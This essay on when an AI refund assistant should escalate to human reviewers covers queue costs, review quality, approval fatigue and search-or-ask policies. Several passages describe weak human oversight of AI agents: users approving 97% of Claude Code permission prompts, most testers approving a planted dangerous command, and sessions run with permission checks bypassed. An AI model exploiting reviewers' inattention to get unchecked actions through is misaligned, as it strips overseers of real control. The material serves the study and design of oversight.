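If a human reviewer can take only 10% of the cases, for example, she should take those where her accuracy exceeds the assistant's by the most. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) show that it can be a mistake to send her the cases the assistant is least sure about.

Suppose the assistant is right about one type of refund 55% of the time and the reviewer 60%, while for a second type the figures are 70% and 95%. The assistant is less sure about the first type, but reviewing one of those refunds saves only $3 in expected error cost, compared with $15 for the second type.

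In general, their rule subtracts a shadow price from each agent's expected accuracy and gives the case to the agent with the highest result. They find that price while the system runs by keeping a "virtual queue" for each agent, a counter that rises when the agent has received more than its share of cases. The counter controls the long-run share of work but doesn't measure waiting time, so a reviewer could receive exactly 10% of the year's cases and still get more than they can handle on 2 January.

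### What to do when too many cases arrive

Suppose 12 contested refunds arrive every hour, and the reviewer can still finish 10. If the assistant escalates them all, the queue grows by about two an hour and reaches 16 cases by the end of an eight-hour day. The table compares four ways to avoid this. Each one's benefit is the error cost it saves compared with letting the assistant guess, minus $8 per review and the cost of delay.

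| Response | Reviews per hour | Mean time to an answer | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, stricter threshold | 9.1 | 67 minutes | $83 |
| Cap of ten cases in the queue | 9.7 | 42 minutes | $92 |
| Triage by stakes | 6 | 15 minutes | $131 |
| Second reviewer | 12 | 9 minutes | $119 |

A lower confidence threshold reduces the flow to the 9.1 cases an hour calculated earlier, and the assistant decides the rest. But a fixed threshold turns cases away even when the reviewer is free. A cap avoids this by admitting every case until ten are waiting or under review, then leaving new ones to the assistant until there is room. It gets more reviews done than the fixed threshold, with a shorter wait. In this example all the cases are equally valuable, so a threshold that moves with the backlog works like a cap. If the cases varied in value, the moving threshold would do better than a cap,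 because it could still admit an important case to a long queue.

In the triage row, a mistake is assumed to cost $100 in half the cases and $20 in the other half, so the average is still $60. A review saves $30 in the first group but only $6 in the second, which is less than the $8 the review costs. The reviewer should therefore see only the $100 cases. This is the most profitable response in the table, but customers with cheap boots always get a guess that is wrong 40% of the time.

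The $119 for a second reviewer assumes that she has other useful work when the queue is empty. If the retailer pays her $80 an hour to handle only refunds, she isn't worth hiring yet, because compared with the cap she would add about $42 an hour in better decisions and save $4 in delay. She becomes worth hiring at roughly 14 contested cases an hour.

If the review load keeps growing, hiring may only delay overload. Naito calculates that with growth of 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. He proposes capping the work admitted for review, measured by things staff can count without judging the content, such as the pages and claims in a patent application. His simulation, which uses assumed rather than measured growth rates, suggests that a cap would gain a median of three years over hiring and training alone. His argument is about fields where anyone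 can submit as much as they like. A retailer's customers can return only what they have bought, although AI may make it easier for them to write long appeals.

Changing the escalation threshold wouldn't help the retailer if its rules required human approval for every refund after day 30 and 12 such requests arrived each hour. Wang and Rachev prove that once mandatory reviews exceed capacity, either the queue grows without limit or the system violates its own safety standard. The remaining options are to add reviewers or to turn requests away at the start. Wang and Rachev also warn that when an AI system suddenly becomes less reliable, reviews become more valuable but the queue also gets longer. Escalating more is then right only if the added risk of error outweighs the harm from added congestion.

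A safe default limits the damage while a case waits. The retailer could freeze the return deadline and tell the customer to keep the boots in their box. If that halved the cost of waiting to $0.40 an hour, escalation would be worthwhile at up to 9.4 arrivals an hour instead of 9.1. The default adds no reviewer capacity, so 12 arrivals an hour would still be more than the reviewer could handle.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, also considers how long an action stays reversible. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than that, human oversight has failed in practice, even with a reviewer on duty. The framework requires the system to treat the action as denied when no reviewer can respond in time. This makes sense for an agent trying to delete a database, because the database can still be deleted later. In the refund case, the same default denies the bereaved customer's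 request before anyone has looked at it, and costs $60 if the refund was due.

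## What human review is worth when reviewers stop checking

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer examines every case she receives. But a reviewer with a long list and an "approve" button can approve cases without reading them, and the assistant's proposal then becomes the final decision. *Review quality*, written v, is the share of escalated cases that the reviewer examines.

### The break-even share

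When the reviewer examines a contested case, the expected error cost is $6. When she approves the assistant's proposal unread, it is $24, the same as if the assistant had acted alone. The escalation costs $10 either way, so its total expected cost is

10 + 6v + 24 × (1 − v) = 34 − 18v

If she examines everything, this comes to $16, as before. Acting alone costs $24, so escalation is cheaper only if she examines more than five cases in nine (v > 5/9). If she examines none, the total is $34, which is the $24 cost of acting alone plus $10 for a review that prevented nothing.

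Experiments usually measure how many mistakes people catch, not how many cases they examine, so it helps to restate the threshold as a share of mistakes caught. In 100 contested cases, the assistant proposes the wrong decision 40 times. A reviewer who examines all 100, and is right 90% of the time whatever the assistant proposed, corrects 36 of those mistakes and overturns 6 good decisions. A reviewer at the threshold, who examines five in nine cases, corrects 20. At these prices, a reviewer who catches fewer than half of the assistant's mistakes is not worth using.

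The formula counts the full $10 even for a case she doesn't read. That is right if she works a fixed shift and the time she saves goes unused. If she spent that time on other useful work, an unread case would cost only the $2 of delay, and she would need to examine just one case in five.

### More cases, less checking

Suppose that review quality falls as the reviewer gets busier, so that v = 1 − n/40 when she handles n cases an hour. Each escalation then gains 18v − 10 dollars compared with acting alone, which equals 8 − 0.45n, and the gain per hour is

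n × (8 − 0.45n)

| Cases per hour | Share examined | Gain per case | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | $6.20 | $24.80 |
| 9 | 78% | $3.95 | $35.55 |
| 12 | 70% | $2.60 | $31.20 |
| 16 | 60% | $0.80 | $12.80 |
| 18 | 55% | −$0.10 | −$1.80 |
| 20 | 50% | −$1.00 | −$20.00 |

The hourly gain from escalation peaks near 9 cases and turns negative near 18. At 12 cases an hour, the average escalation still gains $2.60, but a thirteenth case lowers the hourly total by $3.25 because it makes the reviewer less careful with the other twelve.

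The price stays at $10 here, which leaves out the growing delay in the queue. The reviewer can exceed her earlier limit of ten cases an hour because she doesn't read all of them. The straight line is an illustration, and a real reviewer might stay careful up to some point and then suddenly stop checking. The evidence below bears on whether reviewers start out careful and whether they check less as cases pile up.

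### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. People who get too many requests may start approving them by reflex, which security researchers call *approval fatigue*.

The 97% approval rate isn't proof that this has happened. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. But in the contested refund cases, where 40% of proposals are wrong, the same rate would mean the reviewer examined only about 7% of cases. Interpreting an approval rate therefore requires an estimate of how many proposals deserve rejection.

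Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts in its own product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, so the testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The catch rate falls, as the assumed curve does, but it starts far lower. Even the early rate of 17% is well below the half that a refund reviewer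 needs to catch.

The same data allow an estimate of what a human adds to a good automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A retailer with other safeguards should value its reviewer by the mistakes the reviewer catches that those safeguards miss.

Claude Code's users do review some requests carefully, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and concern what the user wants built. Some of the rejections, though, may reflect a change of mind rather than closer attention.

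Some people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline over months instead of hours. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of code written by humans fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

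Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Fewer than half of the final reviews ended in approval, so these reviewers were still far from approving everything they saw.

### When mistakes are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to find a target object in cluttered images that imitated x-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a version that always had 20 targets. Observers missed about 20% of them when there were 40 bags and about 40% when there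 were 1,000.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also found it among professionals. People may miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that participants missed far fewer targets when they could correct their last response, but later experiments with realistic luggage images still found the effect when people had that option. An undo button may therefore help reviewers who approve something by accident, but it won't help those who never noticed the mistake in it.

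These percentages come from searching for objects in pictures, so they don't apply to judging refunds. But refund reviewers probably also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rarer, which would matter for a retailer that escalates too much. Ten contested cases contain about four wrong proposals. If the retailer also escalates 90 clear cases in which the assistant makes one mistake, the reviewer's cases contain about 5 mistakes in 100 instead of 4 in 10. The clear cases weren't worth a $10 review, and adding them may make her more likely to miss mistakes in the contested ones.

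One kind of mistake can be rare even when mistakes overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects misread purchase dates could overlook the one customer a month whose case depends on a bereavement.

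### Deferring to the assistant

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people on a task much like checking a proposed refund decision. Each person saw ten tables of company emissions and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the written rules.

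Contested refunds are all of that last kind, and 31% is below the break-even point of one half. A retailer's reviewer should do better than online workers who had just read a short tutorial. Both deference and the difficulty of the task may also contribute to the 31%, and the experiment can't separate them because nobody did the task without a suggestion. Still, participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptical ones, which difficulty alone doesn't explain.

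Other results are evidence against the simple explanation that reviewers check less as their trust grows. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. Ten tables may be too few for a habit to form. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also had no consistent effect. When people had to supply the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, but their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% otherwise, because the suggestions they stopped rejecting included correct ones.

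Studies of doctors more clearly separate the effect of deferring to AI from the effect of case difficulty. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. One group could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, scored 73.3%. The physicians did not have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

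Experience offers some protection against being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a wrong rating from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

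These doctors did look at the cases, so v can't account for the whole problem. Suppose that seeing the assistant's proposal lowers the refund reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 80% on the cases she examines. A review then saves at most $12 instead of $18, so she has to examine more than five cases in six, rather than five in nine, for reviews to be worth $10 each.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, a US health insurer, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. They reported that the company's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through one system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the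 patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors failed to examine cases, and said it had created the system to speed up payment. The Hospitalist reports that members later sued the company.

If the former employees are right, review quality was close to zero. At the refund reviewer's wage of $80 an hour, a 1.2-second signature costs less than 3 cents, but it prevents almost no mistakes. The documents don't show how many of the denials were wrong. The software may have been right about most of them, just as most Claude Code commands may deserve approval. Unlike in the Claude Code case, though, the speed itself is evidence that reviewers weren't checking, because 1.2 seconds is too short to read a file.

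Once a denial cost almost nothing, it also made financial sense to refuse many small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying these claims had been cheaper. Much of the cost of a wrong refusal fell on patients, and Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal. The physician Nick van Terheyden did appeal, and an outside reviewer approved his $350 blood test seven months after he took it.

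### False assurance and misplaced blame

A retailer that doesn't know its reviewers have stopped checking will expect 1,000 contested cases to cost $16,000. With no real review they cost $34,000, which is $10,000 more than if the assistant had decided them all. The retailer may also let the assistant handle larger refunds because it believes a human checks them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy gives it.

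The reviewer may then take the blame for decisions she had no real chance to judge. At 20 cases an hour, she has three minutes for each. If her screen shows only "Refuse: day 45, limit 30" above an approve button, she can't know that the customer's father died, but her name still goes on the refusal.

Screens sometimes don't give reviewers the information they need. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt didn't tell users enough to judge what the command would do. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The tool doesn't display the 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it.

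Blaming the reviewer may also leave the cause in place. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the retailer replaced its reviewer but kept the same screen and workload, the new one would probably behave the same way.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

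The most direct remedy is to send the reviewer fewer cases. On the assumed curve, cutting them from 16 an hour to 9 raises the hourly gain from $12.80 to $35.55, even though the assistant has to guess on the other seven. The reviewer should keep the contested cases with the most at stake and lose the clear ones, so a larger share of the cases she sees will contain mistakes. The retailer would still need to check a small random sample of the cases the assistant decides alone.

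Seeded test cases measure review quality directly. The retailer inserts proposals it knows are wrong and counts how many the reviewer catches. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests, with a block that stops the planted action from taking effect. Wolfe and his colleagues used the same approach at a Boston breast-screening service, where they inserted 100 known cases into the normal workflow, one or two a week. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers among them.

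If one case in 20 is a test, testing adds about 50 cents to the cost of each real case. A reviewer who handles nine cases an hour needs nearly six weeks to see 100 tests. If she catches 60 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, which is just precise enough to tell whether she is above the break-even rate of 50%.

Tests can also make people more alert, although perhaps only to the kind of mistake the tests contain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets into a visual search and told participants afterwards whether they had answered correctly. Participants then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. Eye tracking showed that people looked more for the features of frequently tested targets and did not inspect more items.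 If a retailer tested its reviewers only with wrong dates, they would probably improve mainly at catching wrong dates.

Making reviewers more alert can also make them raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses, including pairing up searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, suggests that people take the bursts as a sign that targets are common, so they remain readier to report one. In the refund case, a false alarm means overturning a correct decision, which costs $60 like any other mistake. Because 60 of 100 contested proposals are right and 40 are wrong, each extra percentage point of false alarms cancels the benefit of catching 1.5 percentage points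 more of the mistakes. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, it would cancel the benefit of catching 19 points more.

The retailer could also hide the assistant's proposal until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Agudo and colleagues tried this with members of the public in Spain, who used witness statements to judge whether defendants were guilty. When the AI was wrong, people were more accurate if they saw its assessment after giving their own judgment rather than before. They describe an earlier food-choice experiment that found the same pattern, but judging first didn't remove the bias completely.

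Deciding from scratch takes longer. If it adds two minutes to a six-minute review, each review costs another $2.67 in labour, and review quality has to rise by about 15 percentage points to cover that cost. A retailer whose reviewer already examines 90% of cases would lose money on the change, while one whose reviewer examines half could gain a lot.

A system can also direct reviewers' attention to doubtful proposals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues. The trial doesn't show which cue helped, and a light that was wrongly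 green might encourage physicians to defer to a bad recommendation.

Minimum review times have less support. Forcing slower responses was one of the six attempts by Wolfe's group that didn't help. Long waits don't prove careful reading either. The code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 13.5 hours to respond in their later reviews, up from 3.9, while writing fewer comments. A reviewer can let a timer run while she does something else. But a six-minute minimum per case would prevent her from signing fifty refusals at once and limit her to ten cases an hour, close to the best volume on the assumed curve.

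## Which remedy to try first, and when to keep the answer

In most of the examples so far, the assistant faced a single known gap, but in practice it often can't tell which gap it faces. When a customer writes in January about boots she bought in December, a memo may settle the case, or the refund may depend on something only she knows. The assistant can try one remedy, then another if the first fails, so the order affects the total cost.

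### Chance of success per dollar

Suppose a search of the guidance has a 10% chance of settling the case and costs $0.10, while a question to the customer has a 60% chance and costs $1. The assistant stops at the first success, so it pays for the second remedy only if the first one fails:

search first: 0.10 + 0.9 × 1 = $1.00

question first: 1 + 0.4 × 0.10 = $1.04

Searching first is slightly cheaper, although the search is six times less likely to work. In general, if p is a source's chance of settling the case and c is its price, source A should come before source B when

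p<sub>A</sub> / c<sub>A</sub> > p<sub>B</sub> / c<sub>B</sub>

The search has a ratio of 1 per dollar, and the question has a ratio of 0.6. A reviewer who settles nine cases in ten at $10 per case has a ratio of 0.09, so she comes last.

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a more general version that he called Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an opening fee and a reward of unknown size. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, which is the size of reward she would need to have in hand to be indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. She should open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

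If every box contains either nothing or the same reward R, a box that costs c to open and has probability p of containing R has a reservation price of R − c/p. The rule is then to open the box with the highest chance of success per dollar first. For an assistant that is 60% sure of its answer, settling the refund is worth $24, so the reservation price is $23 for the search and $22.33 for the question, and the assistant searches first.

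When rewards differ, the best box to open first may look worse by every ordinary measure. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. If the company could develop only one, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But if it can develop both in turn, it should start with omega, because a success there would end the search. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a 2023 survey, explains a similar example by noting that a searcher who opened the safer box first would still open the riskier one whatever she found.

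### When the ordering rule fails

The rule assumes the assistant can try any number of remedies. If the customer will tolerate only one attempt, the assistant should choose the remedy with the highest net value. The question has a net value of 0.6 × $24 − $1 = $13.40 and the search 0.1 × $24 − $0.10 = $2.30, so the assistant should ask, even though it should search first when it can do both.

Weitzman also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Remedies for a refund don't meet this condition, because an empty search makes a missing memo less likely and a contested word more likely. The same ranking still works if exactly one source has the answer, as in a search for a lost object, but it can fail when sources overlap. If two search tools cover nearly the same files, they may have the two highest ratios at the start, but once the first has failed, the second is almost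 useless and the assistant should ask the customer instead. Weitzman thought the best strategy could become very complicated when rewards are related. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that reservation prices still give the best order for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search.

In Weitzman's model, the searcher must open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box unopened, which saves the opening fee but risks a disappointing reward. Doval finds that this option may change both the best order for opening boxes and the point at which to stop. An assistant does something similar when it guesses the customer's reply instead of asking her.

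The most important condition for retrieval is that failures are visible. If one search in a hundred returned an outdated memo that led to a $60 mistake, the average cost of a search would rise from $0.10 to as much as $0.70. At $0.70, retrieval's ratio would fall from 1 to 0.14 per dollar, and the assistant should ask the customer first.

### How long to keep searching

Weitzman's model also rules out searching several sources at once. Wang and colleagues drop this restriction by letting agents keep searching after sending a question and withdraw the question if they find the answer first. In their model, each of several agents has a task with one requirement missing, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of *independent work*, which doesn't need the missing requirement. It can also send a question to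 a human who is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the requirement. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)<sup>k</sup> / [1 − p + p(1 − α)<sup>k</sup>]

Each failure makes it less likely that the requirement is there at all, so q falls as the agent keeps searching.

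For an agent with no independent work left, the best policy has two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second applies once it has asked and the human is unavailable. It should then keep searching as long as

q(k) × (answering cost + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

The cost of notifying the human is missing from this condition because the agent has already paid it.

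Wang and colleagues work through an example with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The human is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods.

| Failed searches | Chance that the next one succeeds | Highest notification fee at which the agent should ask now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.96 |
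| 3 | 8% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.13 |
| 6 | 1% | 93.07 |

The agent therefore asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failure if the fee is 3, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. With a fee of 60, another search is worthwhile even after five failures, because a 2.2% chance of saving the fee is worth about 1.3 and the search and the lost period cost 1.1.

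Once the agent has asked, a successful search avoids the costs of the answer and the wait, which total 3. The agent should then search until five attempts have failed, whatever the fee was. With a low fee, it asks immediately and searches while it waits. With a fee of 60, it makes six searches before asking, more than the five it would make if the question were already pending.

A retailer can use the same formula to decide how many times its assistant should search for the holiday memo before giving up. Suppose p and α are the same as in the example, each search uses different words, and the alternative is to pay $10 for a reviewer who knows the memo. If we ignore the few seconds of delay, a 10-cent search is worth trying while its chance of success is above 1%. That chance is 1.1% after six failures and 0.6% after seven, so the assistant should ask the reviewer after the seventh failure.

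### Why a busy agent should ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to bother the human. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. In their example, one search is enough to reveal whether the records contain the requirement, and the chance that they do is 50%. Notification, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The human is again available half the time. The model gives these expected costs:

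| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No independent work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of independent work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise spend the time waiting. An agent with other work left should ask at once, because it can work while it waits for an answer, whereas a search would delay that work. It should then start working if the human is available and search if she isn't. When the agent has other work, the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A refund assistant that still has to look up the purchase date could likewise ask about the boots first and check the order while the customer types.

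This plan depends on being able to withdraw the question. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, asking at once would cost 4.00, and searching first would be better at 3.60. Withdrawal therefore lowers the cost by only 0.05, to 3.55. Compared with searching first, the plan saves 0.75 in delay and 0.05 in searches, but it interrupts the human more often, adding 0.50 for notifications and 0.25 for answers. In a wider set of cases, withdrawal always lowered the total cost, but in 19–40% of them it also increased the number of questions the human answered. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

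### Several agents, one human

Weitzman's rule is convenient because each box's reservation price depends only on that box. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a single question works when questions share a human. In their counterexample, the human is always available and the agents have no independent work. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its requirement is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that its requirement is there. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the human can resolve it.

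| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the human should answer A, since B can wait. With C as well, she should answer B, because A's own search will probably succeed and leave her free for C in the next period. If she answered A first, B and C would probably both need her afterwards. No fixed score can produce both choices, because it would have to rank A above B in the first case and below it in the second, although neither task has changed.

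Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP). It works like this:

1. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each task if it had its own human.
2. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks if they shared one human.
3. Subtract the two separate costs from the shared cost. The difference is the price of sharing her attention.
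4. Estimate the future cost of any situation by adding up the separate costs and the prices for all pairs.
5. In each period, choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

Suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, both need the human, and neither has work left. If she is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

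The researchers tested PCP on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, which were small enough for them to calculate the lowest possible cost. The singleton policy in the table uses only the separate costs and ignores the sharing.

| Policy | Mean excess over the best cost | Largest excess | Mean saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
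| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

PCP costs 18–31% less than the three simple rules, but most of that saving comes from properly weighing search against asking within each task. The singleton policy does this too, and PCP costs only 1.1% less than it on average. The pairwise prices become more useful as more tasks compete for the human. In simulations with 48 tasks, PCP cost 12.1% less than the singleton policy.

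Bad estimates can cancel PCP's advantage. When Wang and colleagues gave PCP wrong values for the human's availability and the search probabilities, its mean excess cost stayed below 1%, but the worst case reached 10.3%. PCP did slightly worse than the singleton policy when its estimate of the human's availability was 20 percentage points too low.

The policies were also run with language-model agents. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that met a delivery limit the task didn't state. It could do two units of work without knowing the limit, extracting the current quotes and calculating total costs. A search returned six documents, including decoys such as old drafts and requirements for other purchases. GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every step, and a script played the human. There were ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings.

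PCP had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies when the human was always available and searches were expensive. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, PCP saved an average of 11.2% compared with the singleton policy and asked 3.0 questions per set instead of 4.0. A search that cost 1.5 and succeeded 24% of the time wasn't worthwhile if only one agent was considered, but a successful search also left the human free to help the other agents. The saving varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2%, so ten sets are too few to measure it precisely.

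### If a search or an answer can be wrong

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and this held in the experiment with language models. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the requirement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from how they designed the documents and doesn't test the assumption in general. The commercial systems that Do Rosario and colleagues tested were much less reliable when a document lacked the answer.

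False successes change the thresholds considerably. If the risk of an outdated memo raises the cost of a search to $0.70, another search for the holiday memo is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 7%, so the assistant should give up after four failures instead of seven. Mistaken answers from the human would make another search more attractive.

Wang's agents also never act on a guess, so the model can't be used to determine when guessing would cost less than searching or asking. The researchers propose adding guesses, including the cost of redoing work after a wrong one, and searches that can return a wrong requirement. Until then, their thresholds best suit tasks where an agent can check what it finds, such as matching a specification to an order number.

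### Keeping the reviewer's answer

Once a reviewer has decided that bereavement counts as hardship and the retailer has added the ruling to its guidance, the next bereavement case involves missing rule knowledge rather than contested meaning, so a search can settle it. A cost model should therefore spread the cost of the first escalation over every later case that the ruling settles.

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses the same choice in law. The content of a *rule* is decided before people act, while the content of a *standard* is decided afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. "Except in hardship" is a standard, because the reviewer decides what counts as hardship after the customer has missed the deadline. "A death in the immediate family extends the deadline by 30 days" is a rule. Somebody has to work out the content of a rule only once but has to interpret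 a standard in each case, so a rule is the better choice if the same question keeps coming up.

At the refund prices, escalating a case costs $10, and $6 of expected error cost remains. Suppose the reviewer spends another hour, at $80, wording the ruling, checking it against the rest of the policy and adding it to the guidance. If the written ruling is as likely to be right as her individual decisions, the expected error cost stays at $6, but each later case needs a $0.10 search instead of a $10 review. Writing the ruling pays if

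number of later cases × ($10 − $0.10) > $80

which requires at least nine later cases. Over 30 cases, the first review and the writing together come to $3 per case, plus 10 cents for each later search.

The more general condition is

number of later cases × (saving in price + saving in expected error cost) > cost of writing the rule

This also affects the decision to escalate. With 9.5 cases arriving each hour, one more escalation had a net value of −$22 because of the queue. If the ruling would settle 20 later cases, it would save 20 × $9.90 − $80 = $118 compared with reviewing them all, which would justify escalating despite the queue. But the retailer could get most of that benefit by deciding the first case provisionally and sending the question to a reviewer at a quieter time.

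The calculation depends on how many later cases the ruling covers. If only a quarter of hardship requests involve a bereavement, it would take 34 requests to recover the $80, because the assistant also pays for a search when the ruling doesn't settle the case. A broader ruling would cover more requests but would probably be wrong about more of them. Kaplow treats this choice as separate from the one between rules and standards, since both can be simple or detailed.

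He also points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. If the retailer published the ruling, a bereaved customer would know how long she had to return the boots. The $9.90 doesn't include this benefit.

### One clause, two answers

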